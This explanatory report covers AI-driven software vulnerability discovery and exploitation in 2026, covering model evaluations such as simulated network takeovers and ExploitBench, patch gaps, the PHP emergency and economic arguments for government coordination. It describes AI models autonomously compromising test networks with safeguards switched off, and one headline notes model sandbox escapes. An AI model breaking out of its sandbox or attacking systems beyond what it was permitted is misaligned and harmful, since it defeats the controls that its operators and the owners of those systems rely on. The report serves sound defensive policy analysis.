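# Government responses to AI-driven cyber risk: coordinated hardening of critical software and the argument against regulating

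## Software vulnerabilities and what AI changed in 2026

Hospitals, banks, power grids and governments run on software, and nearly all software contains mistakes. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let someone do things the software's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading private records or taking control of a machine. Finding a serious vulnerability used to take a skilled person weeks. In 2026, AI models became able to find them and write working attacks on them with little human help. The same models can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, so security now depends heavily on how fast people fix the vulnerabilities the models find, and on what governments do to help or hurry them.

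### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a program that hospitals use to store X-ray images. Each image file contains a number giving its size, and because of a years-old mistake in the code, the program uses that number without checking it. A file with a false size can therefore corrupt the program's memory, and a skilled attacker could use that to take over the hospital's server.

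On 1 March an independent researcher notices the flaw. To confirm it is real, she writes an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Hers only crashes a test copy of the program. On 3 March she tells the company privately and gives it 90 days before she publishes the details. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and 90 days is the usual period, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research.

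The company reproduces the crash, judges how serious it is and reserves a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. Large software makers issue numbers for their own products. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of the market for software flaws, a researcher whose report is ignored can get a number from an independent issuer and publish without the maker's cooperation. Here the company cooperates, and on 20 May it releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The CVE entry becomes public the same day.

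Each hospital remains exposed until it has tested and installed the patch. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old program with the new one and work out what the company changed. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. For a hospital that installs the patch on 20 September, the gap is four months. Remediation, the whole work of removing the flaw from systems in use, is complete at that hospital only then. If attackers use the flaw in the meantime, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add it to the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. CISA protects civilian federal networks and advises industry.

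If a criminal had found the same flaw in February, the attacks would have begun before the company knew anything was wrong. The flaw would then have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers learn of or use before a fix exists.

Mosk compared 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 with CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck. Attackers had exploited about 1% of them within two or three months of publication. The true share may be higher, since the catalogs list only exploitation that someone noticed and reported. Even so, most of the work in this field consists of fixing flaws that nobody will ever attack, because nobody can tell in advance which flaws will be attacked.

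The researcher stays silent for 90 days on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw while the company works on it. For a long time that was a reasonable assumption. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But that estimate dates from a time when finding flaws took scarce human labor, and it is much less reassuring once many people can use similar models to search the same code.

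### How AI models find flaws

Automatic tools for finding bugs have existed for decades. Some feed a program malformed input, others scan its code for suspicious patterns, and both produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them false alarms. People had to sort out the real flaws, prove them and repair them.

Language models can take over much of that human work. Mosk describes the procedure for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests each guess, and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with better reasoning about code and a greater capacity to work alone.

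AI saves the most work where a guess is very easy to check. The X-ray flaw is an example. It is a memory-safety flaw, which means that a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The program crashes only when a guess is right, so the model can try thousands of guesses without supervision. Such flaws make up about 17% of the CVEs published from January 2024 to September 2026, by Mosk's count, and about 36% of those in the products of the large US firms that got Mythos Preview early. Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a hospital's system lets a receptionist open psychiatric records, for example, a model can recognise the fault only if it understands who should see which records.

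XBOW, a company that builds AI for security testing, rated Mythos Preview well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerabilities and thought it was strongest at reading code. But according to The Decoder, XBOW also found that access to a running system often matters more than access to the source code, because many vulnerabilities arise only from how someone has configured the software.

Lbath and colleagues rated published results by how much of the task a human still had to do, and counted a result only if most of the system's findings held up. By that standard, AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human intervention by October 2025, before Mythos Preview. There was less evidence for patching than for finding or confirming flaws.

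### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. There is reason to doubt a company's claims about what its own product can do, so the outside tests are stronger evidence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test. The first consisted of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

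An exercise of that sort tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

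The network was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In another respect, the result understated the model's ability, because AISI had tested an early version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network, which the early version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that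 this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat both trends, but by how much is unknown because Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt.

The US government's comparison is less favorable to Mythos Preview than summaries of it suggest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published scores for several models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the American models, CAISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. ExploitBench covers 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the flawed program and the patch that fixed it and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag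 problems.

| Model | ExploitBench (% of attack goals reached) | CTF-Archive (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 scores higher on CTF-Archive, but each score has an error of nearly three points, so the two models are too close to rank on that test. ExploitBench is more informative for policy because it gives the model both the flawed program and its patch, which is what an attacker has during the patch gap.

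In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a real leap or good publicity. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reaches a different conclusion for each of two skills. To measure one of these skills, exploiting known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who saw no difference between the two models were often looking at the early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

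The ability to find flaws was harder to judge because models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark of that skill. Epoch AI instead counted the vulnerabilities that companies disclosed. Across 21 large organisations, the number rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Funding may explain much of this increase, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits and a big enough search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In a later and more careful comparison, Mosk found that firms with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. Those firms received the model and the credits together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

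Two further pieces of evidence suggest that the gain in finding flaws was modest. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it unprompted. Mythos Preview also found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools had reportedly already scanned it. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This advantage is useful because false alarms take up maintainers' time. It is also a side effect of the gain in exploitation, because a model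 that can build an exploit has shown that the flaw is real.

### Where models stand in December 2026

By summer, the feat that had made Mythos Preview exceptional was no longer rare. UK AISI and CAISI noted in July that four publicly released models had taken over The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had succeeded in one of ten attempts. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Kimi K3 remained far behind the leading models at exploitation. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

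Anthropic has kept releasing stronger versions of Mythos. It reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds June's Mythos 5 on the company's own security tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) relays a further improvement in finding flaws in November.

The most striking independent result, from 1 December, concerns OpenAI's models. Zero Energy is the hardest of the networks AISI built over the year. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according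 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 also lists the reservations. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public should not expect the released version to give the same help with attacking a company. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the models improved. In April, the best model followed a route laid out for it and took over a weakly defended network in fewer than a third of its attempts. Eight months later, two models found their own way through a better-protected network every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s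 hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Organising, compelling and limiting

A government that wants to reduce the danger can step into the story of the X-ray program at several points.

A government can organise repairs through a clearinghouse, such as the US one under Executive Order 14409. A clearinghouse collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, confirms and ranks the rest, and coordinates fixes. It could take the researcher's report, along with the forty others that AI users might send about the same flaw, and pass the information on. If the company had gone out of business and left the hospitals with a program that nobody maintains, public money could pay for the repair. Neither form of help requires the company or the hospitals to do anything.

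A government can compel organizations to fix software vulnerabilities. A law could set deadlines for a software company to release a patch and for hospitals to install it, or make the company pay for the damage if it sold carelessly written code.

A government can instead limit the models, so that fewer people can find software flaws. It might require staged access, in which selected defenders get a capable model before wider release, or restrict the publication of open-weight models.

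"Regulating" here means requiring companies to fix flaws or limiting the models. A voluntary clearinghouse is not regulation, and neither is a developer's own decision to withhold a model, as Anthropic did in April. Someone can therefore oppose regulation and still want the government to organise repairs. In the tests, Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws, where withholding a model could give defenders some time. Older and weaker models were already good at finding flaws, and limiting the newest ones would not remove that ability.

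## How long it takes to fix software

In the X-ray example, the company needed 80 days to produce a patch and the hospital took another 123 to install it. The example is invented, but real delays are often about as long. To fix a flaw, someone has to confirm the report, then write, test and release a patch. Companies whose products contain the same code then pass the patch on, and users install it. An attacker has far less to do, because an exploit only has to work on some of its targets and the attacker does not care what else it breaks.

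### From report to patch

When a report arrives, the maker has to reproduce the fault, judge its urgency and find the developer responsible for that part of the code. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes how large software companies do this. Silvanovich works for Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities. She writes that in an emergency, companies usually confirm a report very quickly, unless their security staff don't fully know what their software contains or who maintains it.

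Ordinary reports wait longer, and there are now many more of them. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Banks are poorly prepared for such numbers. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) cites Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of the US bank M&T, who says that most institutions have built nothing to handle this volume of findings and that nobody is clearly responsible for how quickly each flaw gets fixed.

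Writing the patch is often easy. The X-ray flaw might need only one added line that checks the size of the image. Testing takes longer because any change can break something else, and how carefully a company tests depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If an update breaks a phone app, the user installs the next version. If an update to the phone's own system stops it from starting, the phone may be unable to receive a corrected version, and the owner has to send it back. An error in a machine that doses drugs could kill someone. Makers therefore test updates on small groups first, and users remain exposed to the flaw during testing.

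Most published figures combine these stages. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* quotes an estimate of 20 to 70 days to develop, test and approve a patch, compared with minutes to days to discover the flaw. The estimate came from a speaker who was promoting repair tools and had a reason to make manual repair look slow. Still, a fix can take longer than that, even at a company with ample resources. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists a flaw in Google's Pixel 10 phone that took about three months to fix, although the people who found it also work for Google.

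Some companies can protect users before a patch is ready by turning off the faulty feature from their own servers. They do this with a switch built into the program, called a feature flag. Because they test both settings in advance, they don't have to send out untested code. Apple disabled group calls in FaceTime this way in 2019, after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. Meta ships two versions of a video-calling library inside one program, so it can introduce a new version quickly and move users back if there are problems. The method works only if the company prepared it before the emergency, and users may lose a feature for a while.

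### From release to installation

Other companies may delay a finished patch. Mobile carriers, for example, check some phone updates before customers get them, although Silvanovich notes that the agreements for these checks usually make exceptions for emergencies. Many makers release updates gradually so that they can stop if something goes wrong. Devices often check for updates only at set intervals, so the last ones cannot get the patch until their interval has passed.

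If the flaw is in a shared component, every product that uses the component needs its own update after the component is patched. Suppose the X-ray program reads its images with a free library that two hundred other products also use. The maker of each product has to notice the new version, build it in, test the result and release an update. The delay varies by product, so no single figure describes this stage. Hospitals often do not know which of their products contain the library, so they do not know that they are waiting for a fix.

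Users then have to install the patch. Many patches take effect only after a restart, which users put off, and some users have slow or expensive connections. Large organisations often test a patch again on their own systems and install it at a time when a failure would do little damage. They also have many patches to handle. Microsoft's October 2026 monthly release fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

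In *The find-fix asymmetry*, the pseudonymous blogger xm4ch1ne (2026) estimates that serious flaws in web applications and similar services take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix, and that this has changed little over the years. That range covers the whole repair, so the patch gap is only part of it.

Two larger data sets cover flaws in the KEV catalog, which organisations have the most reason to fix because attackers are already using them. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found in 2026 that organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years. The share of flaws still open after 7 days and after 30 days rose over those years, while the volume of critical vulnerabilities grew 6.5 times.

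Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers worry about them. But if the volume of flaws grew 6.5 times and the share left open rose only somewhat, organisations must have fixed far more flaws than before, which suggests they are not simply neglecting the work. Verizon's drop from 38% to 26% could also come from a growing number of flaws. The share fixed would fall by that much if organisations fixed the same number as before while the total rose by about half. Both results are consistent with organisations lacking the capacity to keep up.

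### How long attackers need

Google said in 2026 that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation had fallen from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days in 2026. Ishii (2026), in the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, repeats both figures. Taken literally, they mean attackers became about 300 times faster in six years.

The figures probably come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives the site's average time to exploit as nearly a year in 2021 and just over a day in 2026, which fits Google's numbers well. The site defines this as the time between the date the US National Vulnerability Database published a flaw and the earliest date any of the site's sources records an exploit. It includes only flaws with a known exploit, a small minority,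 so it cannot show how soon a typical flaw is attacked.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, instead measures the average time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. A negative number means attacks began before the patch was released. The table shows Mandiant's averages, as compiled by xm4ch1ne, beside the clock's medians from Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*.

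| Period | Zero Day Clock: median time from publication to first exploit | Mandiant: average time from patch to first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 771 days (2018 only) | 63 days |
| 2020 | – | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 84 days (2021 only) | 32 days |
| 2023 | 6 days | 5 days |
| 2024 | 4 hours | −1 day |
| 2025 | Zero (most exploits came before publication) | −7 days (estimate) |

Google has published two figures for 2020, 1.3 years and 44 days. The two series nearly agree for 2023 but differ by a factor of twelve at the start. Their definitions explain only some of the gap, because makers usually release a patch at about the time the flaw becomes public. Poor early records are a likelier cause. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that almost nobody was systematically tracking exploited flaws in 2018. Neither VulnCheck nor CISA's catalog existed yet. If attackers used a flaw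 in its first week and nobody recorded it, the earliest record may date from years later. Jericho also complains that the site does not clearly define "exploit", which could mean a rough demonstration, a reliable tool or an actual attack.

The most recent averages in the series have the opposite bias. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 2, 10 and 600 days after publication. The average delay is 204 days, but someone who calculates it a month after publication sees only the first two attacks and gets 6 days. Every average for flaws published in 2026 has this problem, because none of those flaws can yet have a delay of more than a year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) warns that its own counts for recent periods will keep growing for this reason. It also found that early exploitation held steady in the first half of 2026.

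Mandiant's series also shows that attackers have become faster. But much of the 300-fold change comes from missing records at one end and missing time at the other, so it is a poor basis for setting a deadline.

### What faster patching can prevent

Patching quickly still helps even when, as the negative averages indicate, the first attacks come before the patch. It is too late for the first victims, but more attackers usually follow once a flaw is public. For example, an AI agent belonging to the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that became public in February 2026. Google's threat analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined by the seventh day (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). A customer who installed the patch on the third day would have avoided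 all of the attacks that Google observed.

The same analysts counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for dangerous flaws, and less to a large number of new zero-days. VulnCheck, which uses a different catalog, reports steadier figures, so the rise in attacks is less certain than the rise in disclosures.

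AI makes it faster to turn a patch into an exploit. In November, Google reported that an AI framework had done this without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which Silvanovich calls a reasonable but imperfect model. It is least accurate for attackers who have only open-weight models. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models at this work. But open-weight models have improved since then, and defenders cannot count on that gap for long.

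Under a simple model, almost all affected systems are still unpatched when attackers move this fast. If half of the systems install a patch within 30 days and the rest keep patching at the same steady rate, the share still unpatched after *t* days is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/30. That share is about 96% after 1.6 days, about 93% after 3 days, and 25% after 60 days.

Three days is also the deadline that the US government now sets federal agencies for fixing some flaws. Owners would have to patch ten times as fast to leave only half the systems unpatched on day 3. To leave only a tenth unpatched, they would have to patch half within the first 22 hours. These figures assume a steady rate of patching, but actual rates vary. Phones and browsers that update themselves may all be patched within days, while some hospital servers are never patched. Still, an organisation that installs patches monthly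 will be exposed to nearly every attack that arrives in the first few days.

From 2021, Project Zero gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and kept the details secret for another 30 while users installed the patch. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, because attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once and the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. It will now publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw to the maker, whether or not a fix exists, with few exceptions. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

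The software makers that Project Zero consulted worried that if it cut its deadline immediately, attackers would learn of flaws that nobody had yet fixed. They also worried that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change in response. The same three objections would apply to a deadline imposed by law.

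### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents helped researchers find vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. OpenAI then led a coalition of researchers and security companies that worked on the repair for about two months. Two of the flaws were critical and could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password, and some of the flaws were more than ten years old, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026).

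The emergency became public on Wednesday 21 October, when PHP's maintainers released fixed versions. The FBI warned that attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on web servers, and told operators to take their sites offline if they could not update them immediately. Governments and companies worked through the night. On Thursday many government sites were working normally, but Britain said that some services might be offline during the repairs. Japan took parts of some government websites down as a precaution, though its government had received no reports of damage from attacks. Finland said its disruption was over, but it was still restoring missing content.

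Operators could not all install the patch at once. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, told reporters that different kinds of software needed different patches. Some organisations were still waiting for theirs, and others had to test them. Even an installed patch did not always protect a site. Syed and Khan (2026) note in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that a server may keep running the old, vulnerable process after an administrator installs the new package. The administrator then has to make sure the old process has stopped.

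OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. But Syed and Khan report that the cloud company AWS observed attempts to exploit them before the public announcement. AWS did not know whether any of those attempts succeeded on real systems, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI. Still, the attempts mean somebody outside the coalition knew enough to try. Two months of secrecy gave the maintainers time to prepare a fix, but may also have given a few attackers time to use the flaws while nobody else could defend against them.

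Unlike most software, PHP had active maintainers, two months of help from a leading AI company, and governments on several continents publicising the patch. Most affected organisations probably got through the emergency with a lost night or a day offline, but a hospital could not have switched off its X-ray server so easily.

### When reports arrive faster than repairs

PHP's maintainers had one emergency to deal with. Most organisations have to fix flaws continuously, and then it matters whether they can keep up.

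Suppose a software maker receives 12 valid reports of flaws a week and can fix 10. Its backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 after a year. If the maker takes reports in order, a new report then waits more than ten weeks. If AI triples the reports to 36 a week while the maker still fixes 10, the backlog after a year is 1,352, and a new report waits more than two and a half years. The extra reports don't lead to extra repairs, so they help only if the maker uses the longer list to choose more dangerous flaws to fix first. They can do harm if the finders publish flaws on a fixed deadline, because attackers then learn of flaws that nobody has repaired.

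Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs for the year by September, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of the year.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a paper from June, turns the backlog problem into a mathematical model. Each system contains a pool of *U* flaws that nobody has found yet. Without AI, people find a fraction λ of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that rate by *k*. Only a share θ of the findings needs action, and the organisation can fix at most μ of them per period. While there is a backlog, it changes by

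θ*k*λ*U* − μ

in each period. It grows whenever θ*k*λ*U* is larger than μ. AI can therefore push an organisation that was coping into one that is falling behind, even if nothing else changes.

But the pool of undiscovered flaws also changes, because developers add new flaws while discovery and the retirement of old code remove them. If AI finds flaws faster, reports surge at first, which Faghani calls a discovery shock. The pool then shrinks until people find new flaws only about as fast as developers create them. In the long run, the number of reports depends on how many flaws developers write, however good the AI is at finding them.

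The surge can still last a long time. Suppose software has a pool of 10,000 undiscovered flaws, with 10 added and 10 discovered each week, and every discovered flaw needs fixing. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, reports jump to 100 a week, then decline toward 10 as the pool shrinks toward 1,000. An organisation that can fix 20 a week, twice what it needed before AI, would take about 17 years to clear the backlog. One that can fix 50 a week would take less than four. If the model is roughly right, temporary extra repair capacity would help a great deal, because much of the extra work comes from old flaws that people only have to fix once.

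Faghani adds two effects. An overloaded team gets worse at picking out the dangerous flaws, so these wait behind harmless ones. An attacker who breaks into one system can also move on to connected systems, and can do so more easily if those have backlogs of their own. Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws by factors from 1 to 10. In a network with a few highly connected hubs and discovery eight times faster, he compared doubling repair capacity with dividing the network so that break-ins spread less easily.

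In his simulation, most of the benefit came from doubling repair capacity rather than dividing the network. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with the divided network, and 0.62 with both. These results conflict with his abstract, which suggests that dividing such a network can limit the spread better than faster repair alone.

All of these results depend on invented numbers. Faghani did not fit the model to any real organisation, and he describes the results as a check on how the model behaves, not a measurement of real risk. Few organisations could observe one important parameter, which sets how much a backlog helps an attacker to spread. The model also speeds up discovery equally for every kind of code and leaves out attackers who choose their targets. A backlog grows when reports outnumber repairs even without these assumptions, but the size of the danger depends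 on all of them.

### Software that is hard to change

Almost every stage takes longer when the software is old. Legacy software is software still in use that is hard to change because its makers, documentation or support are gone. Suppose the company behind the X-ray program closed in 2015. Nobody is there to receive the researcher's report or send out an official update. If the source code, the version that programmers read and edit, has disappeared, an engineer has to work from the finished program and guess what each part does. If the source code survives but the people who understood it have left, the engineer can write a patch but cannot easily tell what else it will break. The original tests would help, but they are often gone too.

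Bank software can also be hard to repair. In an article that Kutler and Weldon cite, the consultancy Deloitte describes a bank's technology as typically a patchwork of free components, outside platforms, cloud services and heavily regulated transaction systems. One repair may need the agreement of several companies and regulators, and each connection between the parts needs testing.

Factories and power stations often have to delay software updates because their machines are hard to stop. An update that restarts a controller has to wait until the plant can do without that controller. US nuclear reactors typically run for 18 to 24 months between refuelling shutdowns, so an update that requires a shutdown may wait more than a year, even if the patch was ready in a week. Plants with spare controllers can update them one at a time, but many older plants were not designed with spares.

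Safety rules also delay fixes. A certificate for an industrial safety controller covers a particular version of its software, so a maker that changes the software may have to prove again that the controller shuts the machine down when it should. Medical devices raise the same concern, but the legal obstacle is smaller than people sometimes claim. In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration said that it generally does not need to review a change made only to improve a device's security. The maker still has to show that the device works, and the hospital still has to take it out of use to install the patch.

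Software that is still supported can also go unpatched. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS hospital and health trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they needed only an ordinary update.

An organisation can isolate old software instead of rewriting or replacing it. The hospital can put the X-ray server on a separate network that only a few machines can reach. The flaw remains, but fewer attackers can get to it. Doctors elsewhere may need those images, though, and every connection the hospital opens for them gives an attacker another way in.

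### Replacing encryption

Moving to quantum-resistant encryption takes longer than patching. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST published the first standards for replacements in August 2024. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set a timetable for organisations to find out where they use the old methods by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

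Replacing an encryption method takes this long because encryption is part of almost everything, including web browsers, payment cards and the check that a software update is genuine. Both ends of a connection need the new method before either can drop the old one, so a single old machine can hold back everything that communicates with it. Some devices have their encryption built into the hardware, and their owners have to buy new ones. Delay also does damage that can't be repaired later, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the old method fails.

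In the first days of December 2026, US officials urged organisations to switch to replacement encryption methods faster because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cyber agency said that these discoveries were separate from the results Anthropic had published that week on the replacement methods. On 3 December NIST said that it remained confident in its standards, so organisations have no reason to wait for different ones. But an organisation that has not found where it uses the old encryption cannot respond overnight the way website operators did in October, because it does not know what to replace.

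## The economic case for government coordination

Some delays in fixing software have technical causes, but others occur because the people who could fix a flaw sooner would gain little by doing so. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) applies his argument to the flaws that AI now finds.

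The case for government coordination rests on four claims. Those who could fix a software flaw do not bear all the harm it causes. Everyone uses open-source code, but few pay for its upkeep. Many parties scan the same code and report the same flaws. And no firm can see which flaws matter most to the country. If these claims hold, firms acting in their own interest will skip repairs worth making, and a government could improve on that even without forcing anyone to act.

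### Harm that falls on others

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a company can fix a flaw for $200,000, and the fix would lower the chance of a breach by two percentage points. A breach would cost the company $5 million and cost others, such as customers whose orders stop, $20 million. The fix is worth 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, to the company, so it declines. The fix is worth 2% of $25 million, or $500,000, to society as a whole, so the company's decision causes society a net loss of $300,000 after subtracting the price of the fix.

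At that price, the company would pay only for a fix that lowered the chance of a breach by at least four percentage points. Society would gain from any reduction above 0.8 points, so the company would skip every worthwhile fix that falls between those two figures.

The fix costs only $100,000 more than it is worth to the company. A government could close that gap by paying half the cost, or by supplying a tested patch that brings the company's own cost below $100,000. Legal liability for the harm to others would also work, because the company would then count the whole $25 million. But an externality does not always justify government help. If a breach would cost the company itself $12 million, the fix would be worth $240,000 to it, enough to justify the expense regardless of what others could lose.

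In the example, others lose four times as much as the company. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found about the same ratio in a real attack. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released malware called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Eight listed companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, reported losses of about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, and most of that loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. The losses did not spread measurably to the victims' own suppliers or to the customers' customers.

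NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack up to that time, so the ratio for an ordinary breach may be quite different. The companies NotPetya hit also bore some of the cost of the harm to their customers. Their share prices fell by about 5% after they disclosed the damage, and affected customers were more likely to leave. A company that expects to lose customers this way already takes part of those customers' losses into account.

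In 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at several plants for weeks. The German broadcaster DW reported that it cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, including the company's own losses, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, so taxpayers took on some of the risk.

Cyberattacks can also harm people who have no dealings with the victim. After ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by about 35% (Dameff et al., *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023). Maersk's customers could look for another shipping line, but patients in those ambulances had no way to make the hospital group pay for its weak security.

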